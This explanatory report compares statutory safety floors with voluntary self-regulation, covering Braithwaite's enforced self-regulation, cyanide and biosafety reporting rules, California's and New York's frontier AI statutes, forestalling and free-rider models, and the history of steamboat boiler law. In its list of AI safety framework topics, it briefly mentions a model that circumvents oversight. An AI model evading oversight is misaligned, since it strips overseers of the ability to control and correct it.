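# Statutory Safety Floors and Voluntary Self-Regulation in High-Risk Research and Industry

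## What a statutory floor is and how it differs from self-regulation

A statutory safety floor is a minimum standard that a legislature sets, or empowers an agency to set, for everyone who carries on a dangerous activity. Firms may exceed the standard but may not fall below it. The main alternative is self-regulation, in which an industry, a profession or a research community writes safety rules and applies them to itself. Both often govern the same work. A mine that extracts gold with cyanide, for example, may follow an international industry code, its owner's internal manual and the safety law of the country where it operates.

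The balance between statutory floors and self-regulation has shifted in many industries. Nash recounts in *Industry Codes of Practice* that before 1970 US chemical companies managed their environmental impacts largely as they saw fit, and that by 1980 Congress had passed the major environmental statutes that ended this freedom. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also began by writing their own safety documents. California and New York have since made some of that practice compulsory.

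### From a promise to a law

Thomann (2017), in *The Notions of Regulation and Self-Regulation in Political Science*, sorts political scientists' many definitions of regulation by what is regulated, who regulates and how. Three useful questions about a safety rule are who writes it, who checks compliance and what happens to a firm that breaks it.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a firm or group of firms to make or keep. Self-regulation is somewhat firmer when firms have a common body, such as a trade association, write the commitments. But associations have reason to be lenient, because they depend on members' dues and unhappy members can resign. Nash counted only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States that had written environmental codes. One of these codes is the chemical industry's Responsible Care. The associations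 asked members to go beyond legal minimums, but the codes contained no performance standards, except that some required members to obey existing law. Members had to take measures "appropriate" to the risk, and each member decided for itself what was appropriate.

A funding condition binds only those who accept public money, and the funder enforces it by withdrawing the money.

Enforced self-regulation is a hybrid of statutory regulation and self-regulation. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed that government compel each company to write safety rules for its own circumstances. An agency would approve the rules or send them back if they were too weak, and citizens' groups could comment on the draft. The company would pay for its own inspectors, and government inspectors would check that these were independent and tough enough. Breaking the company's own rules would be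 an offence. Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, uses the broader term meta-regulation, or management-based regulation, for deliberate efforts to get firms to create internal rules.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The firm | The firm, and any outsider who takes an interest | Bad publicity, if anyone notices |
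| Industry code | A trade association or similar body | That body, or auditors it recognises | Loss of certification or membership |
| Funding condition | The funder | The recipient's own committee, and the funder | Suspension or loss of the money |
| Enforced self-regulation | The firm, usually with an agency's approval | The firm's inspectors, under an agency's supervision | Legal penalties for having no plan or for breaking it |
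| Direct legal duty | The legislature or an agency | A public regulator | Fines, loss of a licence, prosecution |

The last two rows both involve a statutory floor, but floors can differ greatly in how much they require. In Braithwaite's model, the agency would reject any company rule that fell short of minimum standards in legislation. A weaker floor requires firms to have a plan and follow it, but lets them decide what the plan contains.

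### One duty in five forms

The duty to report a serious accident within a set time exists in almost all of these forms. A mining company, for example, might promise on its website to disclose every cyanide spill within a day. Journalists can criticize the company if it breaks the promise, but the promise gives them no right to inspect the mine. The company also decides what counts as a spill and can withdraw the promise by deleting the page.

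The gold industry's code requires more. Companies that sign the International Cyanide Management Code must notify the International Cyanide Management Institute, which runs it, of any significant cyanide incident within 24 hours. Under the institute's *Signatory and Certification Process* (2022), the first notice should give the date and nature of the incident and a contact person, and the institute requests the cause, the effects and any clean-up measures within seven days. The institute's *Implementing the Cyanide Code* adds that a bare count of the year's incidents does not meet the code's intent. Even a report to a government regulator may not suffice unless the public can see it. Compliance is nevertheless "entirely voluntary". A certified mine needs an outside audit every three years and can lose its certificate if it fails, but the code does not stop it from producing gold.

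US biology laboratories have the same duty as a condition of funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal funder of biomedical research, has guidelines for work with recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids, which are DNA and RNA that researchers have joined or made artificially. According to NIH's *FAQs on Incident Reporting* (2022), laboratories must report significant accidents within 30 days. They must report a spill or accident immediately if it causes an overt exposure at biosafety level 2, or an overt or potential exposure at the high-containment levels 3 and 4. Under NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, the guidelines apply to every such project at an institution that receives NIH support for this kind of research, including projects that NIH does not pay for. An institution that fails to comply may lose its award. A company that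 takes no such money is not bound by this condition, although separate federal regulations apply to anyone who holds certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which closes on 19 October, proposes replacing the guidelines with a new biosafety policy.

Under Braithwaite's model, the law would require the mine to write a plan with its own reporting deadline and submit it to the agency for approval. Missing the approved deadline would be an offence even if a neighbouring mine had a longer one. Similarly, South Africa's mine safety act can oblige an employer to prepare and implement a code of practice on health and safety. A government guideline there recommends that mines consult the voluntary Cyanide Code when they review these codes, so a voluntary text can enter a document that the law obliges the mine to implement.

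According to WorkSafe Western Australia (2025), the state's workplace safety regulator, any uncontrolled release of cyanide into a work area is a notifiable incident under state law, even if no one needs treatment. The business must notify the regulator immediately, at any hour, and preserve the scene once the area is safe. This duty also covers mines that never signed the Cyanide Code, and no mine can opt out of it.

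Legislatures have begun to do the same for AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's law allows 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The length of a deadline is a poor guide to how binding it is, since the voluntary Cyanide Code's 24 hours are far shorter than NIH's 30 days or California's usual 15.

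### The parts of a floor

The US Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, as Braithwaite described it in 1982, has most of the parts a statutory floor needs. The first is scope, or who must comply. The act covers coal and other mines. Other statutes apply only above a threshold of size or hazard. For AI, legislators have based this threshold on the computing power used to train a model.

The duty may prescribe a method, a result or a plan. Roof falls were the leading cause of fatal accidents in mines, and the regulations set standards for seven kinds of roof support. An operator could also devise its own plan if it gave miners at least the same protection. The Mine Safety and Health Administration approved these plans. It also granted about 600 petitions to vary other safety standards, and each took roughly three person-days to investigate and approve.

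Evidence of compliance came partly from the mines, where designated miners checked the workings for hazards before each shift and recorded what they found in a book that inspectors could read. Sanctions ranged from civil fines to prison. An official of the Vanhoose Coal Company received a 60-day sentence for failing to follow an approved roof plan, after a roof fall killed one miner and injured another. Braithwaite knew of no other executive who had gone to prison for breaking rules that a company had written and a government had ratified.

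A statute must also settle how much room it leaves for stricter rules. Firms are normally free to exceed the minimum, and some do so by a wide margin. Braithwaite cites a presidential commission's 1980 staff report, which found 21 lost-workday injuries per 200,000 hours in Westmoreland Coal's underground mines and 3 in United States Steel's, although both companies worked under the same federal law. Geology may explain part of the gap, but the common floor still left wide differences in safety above it.

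Local governments' power to set their own safety rules is less certain. Boston University's *Incident Reporting Requirements for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* requires the 30-day accident report to go to the city's health commission as well as to NIH, whereas California's AI statute overrides new city and county rules on the same risks. U.S. lawyers call it preemption when federal law overrides state law.

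How strict a statutory floor should be and how strong its sanction should be depend on each other. Braithwaite draws on a formal argument that the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser published in 1979. Let C(s) be the cost to a firm of meeting a standard of strictness s, p the probability that an inspector detects a breach, and F the cost to the firm if that happens. A firm that considers only costs complies as long as C(s) is no greater than p × F. As the standard becomes stricter, C(s) rises steeply while p × F stays roughly constant. The firms that still comply become safer, but more firms choose not to comply, and beyond some point a stricter standard lowers safety overall. That point differs between firms, which is one of Braithwaite's reasons for preferring rules tailored to each company.

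### The routes open to a legislature

A legislature can write the standard into the statute, as California did with its reporting deadlines. Everyone then knows the rule, but changing it takes another vote. To avoid this, the legislature can delegate by stating the aim in the statute and letting an agency make the detailed rules, as a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may now do for AI. The legislature can still limit the agency's discretion. Braithwaite suggested, for example, that Congress could direct the mine regulator to run its approvals to halve deaths and injuries by a certain year.

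A third route is adoption by reference, in which a statute or regulation names a standard written by an industry body and so makes it binding. This saves the state the work of drafting and gives the industry body considerable influence over the law. The South African guideline lists the Cyanide Code only as a document to consult, so it does not adopt the code.

Under a licensing system, a firm needs permission before it starts. US carmakers need a certificate of conformity with emission rules to sell a vehicle. Chrysler departed from the specifications in its certificate and argued that its cars still met the federal limits, but an appeals court upheld the penalties. Licensing can be slow. According to figures Braithwaite quotes for 1973, the Atomic Energy Commission took an average of six months to approve a nuclear construction permit when only the applicant took part, and 29 months when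 an outside party had full standing.

The remaining routes rely less on direct commands. Funding conditions come close to a floor only in fields where nearly everyone depends on the same funder. Mandatory disclosure can bind a whole industry without requiring any particular level of safety. Firms must publish what they do, and customers, investors and the press judge it. A liability rule makes a firm pay for the harm it causes. If the legislature adds a safe harbour, which reduces or removes that liability for firms that followed a recognised standard, the standard may work as a floor even without inspectors.

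### AI safety frameworks and self-audits

A safety framework is a document in which a frontier AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Developers first published these documents voluntarily. The California Legislature acknowledged this in its findings, but added that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

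The ten topics that the statute now requires of large developers are a fair guide to what a framework contains. The central one is a set of thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The framework describes how the developer assesses whether a model has reached a threshold, which safeguards follow, and how the company reviews both before it releases the model or uses it extensively in-house. It also covers the security of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces and that a thief would want to copy. Other parts deal with:

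- outside evaluators, and national and international standards;
- the response to safety incidents;
- risks from the company's internal use of its models, including a model that circumvents oversight;
- internal governance, and the revision of the framework itself.

California requires a developer to describe its approach to each topic and penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework. It does not prescribe the thresholds or the safeguards, and no agency has to approve them. This is enforced self-regulation without the approval step that Braithwaite thought necessary, and how strict the floor is depends largely on what each developer chooses to write.

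In a self-audit, a firm checks its own safety practices and reports the results itself. For a new AI model, the audit usually covers the risk assessments done under the framework, their results, the safeguards in place and any role outside evaluators played. Developers often publish it in a system card, a report released with the model. In a third-party audit, an outside body checks the firm's practices, though the firm, an industry association or the state may choose and pay that body.

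Company inspectors can see things that outsiders cannot. At an Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, Braithwaite found that three inspectors from headquarters came unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. A quality manager elsewhere slipped understrength samples into the laboratory's work to see whether his staff would report them, a test that government inspectors had no legal authority to run. But Braithwaite doubted companies' willingness to act on what their inspectors found. Companies will correct many faults that cost them money or cost nothing to fix, but he expected them to ignore most recommendations that went much beyond that.

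A self-audit may receive little scrutiny. Under the Cyanide Code, a mine working to regain certification can use its own staff for the yearly internal audit, and the institute posts the report without reviewing it.

Giving regulators full access to internal reports may also do harm. In 1978, when the US Food and Drug Administration required drug-testing laboratories to set up internal quality assurance units, industry argued that a unit whose reports went to the government would stop being frank with management. The agency accepted the argument and agreed not to request the findings in routine inspections. Braithwaite preferred to keep such reports private only while management acted on them. If management overruled the compliance director, the director would have to tell the regulator or face criminal liability.

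### Two questions for the evidence

Evidence about why a legislature imposes a floor does not settle whether the floor improves safety, or vice versa. A focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that moves a problem onto the legislature's agenda, may lead to a law that does little good, and a useful law may fail to pass because no such event has occurred.

Regulatory threat, the prospect that a law will follow if firms do nothing, can lead them to adopt or tighten their own rules. The UK government's *Using behavioural insights in developing alternatives to regulation* accepts that such threats work, but suggests that monitoring without an explicit threat may improve outcomes more. Nash hypothesized that industry codes function mainly to deflect regulation. Adopting voluntary rules to make a law less likely is known as forestalling, and when it succeeds there may be no statute to study. If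 the threat of a statute has already made firms safer, comparing accident rates before and after the statute will understate what the threat achieved.

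## Theories of why firms regulate themselves and when legislatures step in

Safety measures that customers do not reward can still be profitable for a firm if the alternative is a law. Economists have modelled these efforts to forestall legislation as a contest between an industry and the people it harms.

### Forestalling a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that to get a law passed, people must find out about a harm, organise and lobby, usually against an industry that lobbies back. In the model, the industry first chooses how far to restrain itself. The public sees the result and decides whether a campaign for a law is still worth the effort and expense. If a campaign goes ahead, the two sides lobby over how strict the law will be. An industry that foresees all this can restrain itself just enough that the public decides not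 to campaign.

The forestalling model adapts an older theory of how an established firm keeps a competitor out of its market. In that theory, the firm overinvests, for example in factory capacity, so that a newcomer would lose money. In the forestalling model, the industry also overinvests, but its investment makes its opponents better off, so they have less reason to seek a law. For example, people who already breathe cleaner air have less to gain from a clean-air law.

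The numbers in this simplified example are invented and do not come from the article. Suppose a law would cut harm by 60 units and cost the industry 50, and any campaign for the law would succeed. Harm, compliance costs and campaign costs are all in the same unit, such as millions of dollars. The industry can instead make a voluntary cut v at a cost of 50(v/60)², so each further unit of reduction costs more than the last. After the voluntary cut, the public would gain only another 60 − v from a law. A campaign that costs K is worth starting only if 60 − v is greater than K, so the industry must cut harm by at least 60 − K to prevent one.

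| | Expensive campaign (K = 45) | Cheap campaign (K = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cut that deters the campaign | 15 | 50 |
| Cost of that cut to the industry | about 3 | about 35 |
| Cost of a law to the industry | 50 | 50 |
| Public's gain from the voluntary cut | 15 | 50 |
| Public's gain from a law, less the campaign | 15 | 50 |
| Harm that remains after the voluntary cut | 45 | 10 |

The public ends up exactly as well off as if it had campaigned and won, and the industry keeps the whole saving. In their fuller model, Maxwell and colleagues establish conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off once the costs of influencing policy are counted. But when campaigning is expensive, three quarters of the harm remains, so a legislator who cares mainly about the harm would not regard self-regulation and a successful campaign as equal.

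The threat of a law does not produce the right amount of safety either. In the example, benefits exceed compliance costs by the most at a cut of 36, but the industry offers much less than that when campaigning is expensive and more when it is cheap. A legislature could also change the result without passing a safety standard, for instance by opening accident records to the public. That would make campaigning cheaper, so the industry would have to offer more.

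But if the people at risk cannot campaign, K is effectively infinite, and the industry has no need to cut anything, however great the harm. These people may live abroad, be too young or not yet born, or have no way of tracing an illness to its source. Someone else has to campaign for them, or the legislature has to act unprompted.

Doubt about whether a campaign would succeed also weakens the threat. If the probability of success is q, the public compares K with q(60 − v), and the necessary cut falls to 60 − K/q. With K = 10 and q = 1/2, the industry needs to cut 40 instead of 50. If q is 1/6 or lower, it does not need to cut at all.

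The example also assumes that the industry cannot undo its cut once the danger of a campaign has passed. That is reasonable if firms have installed chimney filters, but much less so if they have only posted a promise on a website. A promise that people expect firms to drop will not deter a campaign. Firms that want to forestall a law therefore have some reason to choose measures that are hard to reverse.

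Taken literally, the example implies that legislatures never act, because the cut needed to forestall a law always costs the industry less than the law would. Laws would pass only when firms failed to forestall them. An accident can suddenly make a danger obvious and bring campaigners new members and press coverage, as research on focusing events describes. If K drops from 45 to 10, an industry that has cut 15 is 35 short of the cut it now needs, and the public may start its campaign before firms can catch up.

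### Free riders and a shared reputation

Most industries have more than one firm, and each firm would like the others to pay for preventing a law. Suppose the industry in the example consists of ten equal firms, and a law would make each cut 6 units of harm at a cost of 5. With K = 10, the firms must voluntarily cut a total of 50 units to prevent the law. Nine firms can do this for about 4.3 each, which is less than the law would cost them. Eight firms cannot do it for less, because each would have to cut more than the law would require. One firm can therefore stay out and pay nothing, but the scheme collapses if a second leaves. With K = 45, the required cut is only 15 units, which three firms can make for about 3.5 each while the other seven stay out.

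Firms that stay out of a self-regulation scheme free-ride on it, benefiting without sharing its cost. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) cites a 2001 model by Segerson and Dawson in which some firms join because they fear that the scheme would otherwise fail, and stay as long as membership costs them less than regulation would.

Firms share the risk of a damaged reputation as well as the risk of regulation. Lenox points out that customers, neighbours and activists often cannot tell a safe plant from a dangerous one, so they judge the whole industry by its worst accident. After the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, the shares of other chemical companies fell as well. Lenox describes this shared reputation as a commons, like a fishery, because all the firms benefit from it and any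 one of them can ruin it.

A careful firm cannot easily separate its reputation from its industry's by publishing its own record. Outsiders have no comparable figures from its competitors, and activists may single out the firm that discloses the most. The firm therefore has reason to help raise its competitors' standards. If outsiders had good information on every firm, each would earn its own reputation and have less need of a collective scheme, which is an argument for mandatory disclosure.

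Members of a group need some way to punish cheats if they are to police one another. In some New England lobster communities, lobstermen cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfishes. The Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean ostracised members who broke their commercial code. A modern trade association has much weaker tools. Civil law forbids its members to destroy a rival's property, antitrust law forbids them to boycott a rival, and fines may draw scrutiny from antitrust regulators. Any firm can also avoid punishment by resigning from the association.

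Without screening, a scheme that cannot punish its members may mainly attract firms with poor records, a problem economists call adverse selection. These firms benefit most from membership, which can reassure the public and help a firm show a court that it took reasonable care. Lenox and King found that the dirtier firms tended to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code. Moral hazard arises after joining, when a member protected by the scheme's good name spends less on safety. Lenox doubts that shaming and peer pressure are enough to prevent either problem and regards explicit sanctions as necessary.

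### Who should fill in the details

A legislature that acts must also decide who will write the detailed rules. Grajzl and Murrell (2007), in *Allocating lawmaking powers*, compare a government regulator with an industry body whose rules have the force of law. In their model, the legislature passes an outline, whose effects differ from what legislators intended by a random error with variance σ². Whoever holds the rule-making power then corrects the error, at a cost that depends on that body's rigidity, γ. They assume that γ is lower for the industry body, which knows its trade better and works less formally. But delegation also gives producers more power to shape the rules in their own favour.

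A simplified version of the model, without political bargaining and with an impartial government regulator, shows the trade-off. Suppose the legislature aims its outline at the rule that is best for society, and let b be the distance between that rule and the one producers want. With Grajzl and Murrell's cost functions, the expected loss is (γσ² + b²)/(1 + γ), where b is zero for the impartial regulator. If γ is 4 for the regulator and 1 for the industry body, their expected losses are 0.8σ² and 0.5σ² + 0.5b² respectively, so the industry body does better if σ² is more than about 1.7 times b². Delegation is therefore most attractive in fields that change unpredictably, provided that the industry's interests are not too far from the public's.

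In the full model, the government may itself be biased. If it panders to consumers, giving producers more bargaining power can offset the bias. Grajzl and Murrell conclude that self-regulation becomes relatively more efficient as uncertainty, populism and political polarization increase.

### When to require a safety plan

Under Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, each firm works out the details, subject to an agency's approval. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examines when laws of this general type suit a regulator who knows less than the firm.

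Regulation can target a firm's planning, its actions or its results. A technology standard prescribes the action, such as fitting a particular filter, and works well when firms are alike and their methods change slowly. A performance standard limits the result, such as the pollution from a chimney, and works well when the regulator can measure that result cheaply. If firms differ greatly and results are hard to measure, the regulator can require each firm to study its own hazards and plan how to control them.

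Food processing has both difficulties. US meat inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but perishable food may have to leave the plant before the results arrive. Plants also vary too much for one prescribed method. Regulators therefore adopted Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Under this system, a firm examines every stage of production for hazards and identifies the points where it can control them. It sets a limit for each point, monitors it, corrects any breach and keeps records for inspectors. Chemical safety is similarly hard to measure, because serious accidents are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence that a plant is safe.

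A firm's incentives determine whether a law must require it to plan, to carry out the plan, or both. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm compares the cost of planning with the payoff it expects from carrying out the plan, and learns the true payoff only after planning.

| Before planning, the firm expects | After planning, the firm finds | What the law must require |
|---|---|---|
| A net gain | That implementation pays | Nothing |
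| A net loss | That implementation pays | Planning |
| A net gain | That implementation does not pay | Implementation, with openness about the planning |
| A net loss | That implementation does not pay | Planning and implementation |

Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but it does not require them to follow the plan. The state expects firms to find changes that save them money. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

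Requiring firms to implement the measures their planning uncovers, without requiring them to plan, can backfire. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. But if there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it, the expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the firm prefers not to plan.

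Coglianese and Lazer think that firms most often lack enough incentive either to plan or to carry out their plans. The law must then require both, and the regulator must be able to judge both. If the regulator cannot judge the planning, firms will write plans that cost little to follow. This is a risk for California's AI statute, since no agency has to approve a developer's safety framework.

The early record of HACCP shows how hard it can be for regulators to judge firms' safety plans. The Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors only once a year. In about half of those visits, the production line the inspector had chosen was not running, so the inspector could check only the paperwork. Three years after the programme began, most fish processors still had plans that broke the agency's rule. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, but they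 could judge only whether the plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Officials in its two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans. Firms also have reason to leave hazards out of their plans when those hazards are expensive to fix and inspectors are unlikely to notice them.

More detailed planning rules would be easier for inspectors to enforce, but would remove the flexibility that justified the approach. Requiring advance approval lets the regulator reject a weak plan before anyone relies on it. Canada requires such approval for fish processors, while the United States, with fewer resources for the task, does not.

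### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator that finds a breach must also decide how severely to respond. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which includes a revised version of Braithwaite's article, Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the response should depend on how the firm behaves. An inspector who always punishes antagonises firms that would have complied willingly, but other firms will exploit an inspector who only persuades.

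Ayres and Braithwaite propose a pyramid of sanctions. At the base, the inspector explains the problem and tries to persuade the firm to fix it. If the firm keeps refusing, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, then criminal prosecution, then suspension of the firm's licence and, at the top, revocation. The regulator moves back down when the firm cooperates. Most cases should end at the base because firms know that refusing will bring heavier sanctions.

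Ayres and Braithwaite apply the same idea to whole industries. The state starts with self-regulation. If the industry abuses it, the state moves to enforced self-regulation and then to direct rules, first with discretionary and finally with automatic punishment. Self-regulation here relies on a credible threat, much as in the forestalling model.

The pyramid works only if the regulator has the sanctions at its upper levels and firms believe it would use them. A legislature therefore has to create strong sanctions before the regulator can use them to back up persuasion. A threat to revoke a licence may not be believable if the firm runs the only hospital in a region, which is why the intermediate steps matter. Gradual escalation also assumes that the regulator can learn from small breaches, so it is less suitable where the first serious breach may be a catastrophe.

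### The case against statutory floors

In *No Perfect Solutions for Market Imperfections* (2022), the law professor Kidd doubts that regulators can know enough to improve on imperfect markets, arguing that nobody can gather and process the knowledge needed to predict how a rule will affect millions of people. An industry body has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it is closer to the market and has a profit motive to adapt. Required safety plans partly answer Kidd's objection because they use the firm's knowledge, but the food inspections showed that someone in government still needs to understand the plan.

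Regulators may also serve the industry instead of the public, which economists call capture. A rule can be worth millions to a single firm but only a few dollars to each consumer, so the firm has far more reason to lobby. The difficulty of organising discourages the public from demanding a law and also makes it hard for them to defend the law once it passes.

An established firm may welcome a strict rule because it could drive smaller competitors out of the market. Suppose compliance requires a department that costs $2 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with sales of $1 billion and 20% for one with sales of $10 million. Legislatures can limit this effect by exempting small firms, but some small firms are very dangerous.

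However, regulatory capture and the protection of incumbents are poor reasons to prefer self-regulation. Kidd concedes that an industry that writes its own rules is even more likely to use them against new competitors.

Braithwaite's proposal could make capture worse, because an agency that negotiates with one firm at a time may strike cosy deals out of public view. He replied that local people sometimes watch such deals more closely than national campaigners would. Miners' protests, for example, had forced the US mine regulator to reverse its approval of some roof plans. He thought local bargaining was too dangerous for other hazards, such as coal dust, for which he wanted a non-negotiable national limit. A mine that could not meet that limit should, he thought, close. Ayres and Braithwaite would also give public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and a seat at the negotiations.

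Statutory rules also become outdated. Braithwaite warned that regulations written in 1982 would tend to freeze safety techniques as they were that year. Executives at leading drug companies had complained to him that federal rules sometimes forced them to use second-best methods. A general rule is slow to change because it affects many kinds of firm, and each kind raises its own objections. If researchers discover that an industrial chemical causes cancer, years may pass before a new rule takes effect. Under Braithwaite's model, every firm would have to revise its own rules immediately, and willing firms would be following better rules while the agency was still arguing with the others.

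This speed depends on how quickly the agency can approve revisions. Braithwaite reported that most mine plans took only a couple of person-days to approve, but innovative ones could take up to thirty. The Department of Agriculture's backlog suggests that changes to a plan could also wait years.

Kidd also asks why advocates of regulation do not rely more on tort law, which makes those who cause harm pay for it. He accepts that the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent disasters that are very unlikely and very large, because people heavily discount such risks and no payment can fully compensate the victims. Rules imposed in advance may be the only way to reduce the danger. He adds that advocates will be tempted to claim that whatever they want to regulate belongs in this category.

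### Predictions, and the limits of models

These theories lead to several predictions that evidence can test:

- Voluntary action should increase when a law becomes more likely and fade when the threat recedes, unless firms have made it costly to reverse. Maxwell and colleagues found that toxic releases fell as membership of conservation groups, their measure of the threat, rose.
- The firms with most to lose from regulation should carry voluntary schemes, while others stay out.
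- Schemes without outside checks or expulsions should attract firms with worse records and do little to improve them.
- Industries should do little voluntarily about harm to people who cannot organise.
- Legislatures should act mainly after a sudden shock, or after firms have failed to agree among themselves.
- Required safety plans should work better where inspectors can judge the content of a plan than where they can check only that it exists.

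A prediction may prove correct even if the explanation behind it is wrong. A firm may reduce its emissions because it fears a law, because customers complain, or because waste is expensive. It is also hard to infer the threat firms face from what they do. In the numerical example, a voluntary cut of 15 is equally consistent with a campaign that costs 45 and is certain to succeed, and with one that costs 15 and has a one-in-three chance.

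Some conclusions also depend on assumptions that the models do not test. Grajzl and Murrell assume that industry bodies can correct rules more easily than governments can. They also leave out conflicts between an industry body and its members, which is where free-riding arises. In the forestalling example, the public does as well from the voluntary cut as from a law only because the example measures harm and campaign costs in the same unit. People may not accept that equivalence when the harm is a death.

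## Case histories of industries in which disaster or collapse ended voluntary control

Many safety statutes follow a sudden shock, as the forestalling theory predicts. In the six industries below, firms or private bodies controlled a serious danger largely voluntarily until an event discredited the arrangement. Most were already subject to some law, and the event led governments to raise the statutory floor or close a gap in it.

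| Industry | Control before | Event | Binding rule | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US steamboats | Owners' judgement; from 1838, inspectors whom owners paid | *Moselle* explosion, April 1838; further disasters up to 1852 | Acts of July 1838 and August 1852 | Under 3 months; then 14 years to an effective act |
| US medicines | A medical association's approval scheme, beside a 1906 labelling law | Elixir Sulfanilamide, autumn 1937; thalidomide, withdrawn in Germany in November 1961 | Acts of June 1938 and October 1962 | About 8 months; about 11 months |
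| Japanese nuclear power | Operators' own severe-accident measures, beside a licensing law | Fukushima, March 2011 | Act of June 2012; standards of July 2013 | 15 months; 28 months |
| US offshore drilling | An industry association's recommended practice, beside a leasing law | Deepwater Horizon, April 2010 | Agency rule of October 2010 | 6 months |
| US auditing | Peer review between audit firms | Enron, December 2001; WorldCom, June 2002 | Act of July 2002 | About 8 months after Enron |
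| US investment banks | Supervision that each bank could accept or decline | Bear Stearns, March 2008; Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Act of July 2010 | 28 months after Bear Stearns |

### Steamboat boilers

In the 1820s, the owner of an American steamboat decided how strong its boiler should be, and the engineer decided how hard to run it. The industry had no code of its own. Engineers might train for only three months, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). Few engineers understood why many boilers exploded at or near docks. The pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did. The fire kept burning, the water level fell, and the exposed metal weakened.

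Several states tried to regulate first. Alabama required inspections in 1826, and others followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because they covered only travel within each state. Congress considered a bill in 1824, after the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour and killed 13 people, but did not pass it. In 1830, the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst, in what historians consider the first federal research grant. The institute's team blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, including the idea that water broke down into explosive hydrogen inside the boiler.

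A House committee had drafted most of an effective law by 1832. According to the legal scholar Mashaw (2008), its bill would have licensed every steamboat and required boilers to be tested every three months with water at three times their permitted pressure. The committee doubted its own proposal, which never became law. President Jackson asked for legislation in 1833, and his successor, Van Buren, repeated the request. The Senate passed a bill in early 1838. That April the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and the House acted within three months.

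The U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* (1838) required steamboat owners to have boilers inspected every six months and hulls every year. A federal judge appointed the inspectors, but the owner applied for the inspection and paid the inspector five dollars. The act did not say how to test a boiler, and it relied mainly on punishment after an accident. A crew member whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter, and courts had to presume the owner negligent if a boiler burst.

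Ten years later, the Commissioner of Patents gathered complaints about the act for the Senate. Inspectors competed for the five-dollar fees, and the owner of a boat that travelled through several districts could have it inspected in the most lenient one. Judges often lived far from the ports and did not know the inspectors they appointed. Juries would not convict engineers of manslaughter for simple carelessness. The government had brought only 18 prosecutions and won nine convictions, and six of the nine defendants later had their penalties wholly or partly cancelled. The act also required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which in some conditions may have caused explosions. The harsh presumption of negligence had reportedly driven some of the more responsible owners out of business.

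The 1838 act therefore formally set a statutory floor, but owners still chose and paid the people who checked them. Langlois and colleagues found no significant fall in explosions after 1838.

In August 1852, the U.S. Congress replaced this system for passenger boats. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The act limited new high-pressure boilers of standard size to a working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch. It also required fire pumps, lifeboats and a life preserver or float for every passenger. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M is the latest in a series of marine regulatory systems* (2018) adds that boilers needed two safety valves, one of them in a locked grating so that the crew could not tamper with it.

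The act changed the inspectors' incentives as well as the standards. Inspectors received fixed salaries, and the fees went to the Treasury. They could arrive unannounced and license engineers and pilots or withdraw their licences. Inspectors in one district could not cancel a repair ordered in another. A board of nine supervising inspectors made rules for the local inspectors and heard appeals from their decisions. It judged safety devices by their performance and tried not to give any one inventor a monopoly.

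Not all owners opposed the law. Those on the western rivers wanted the government to take over the cost of inspections, and they supported the licensing of engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have solved a free-rider problem, because an owner who hired only qualified engineers had to compete with others who did not.

The death toll that led to the 1852 act is uncertain. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes more than 700 deaths to seven boiler explosions in the preceding eight months, while The Waterways Journal reports a similar number of steamboat deaths from 1847 to 1852. The rates that Langlois and colleagues calculated imply about 240 explosion deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852 and about 1,050 from 1847 to 1852. These figures exclude the eastern rivers and the coast, but they make the encyclopedia's number hard to accept.

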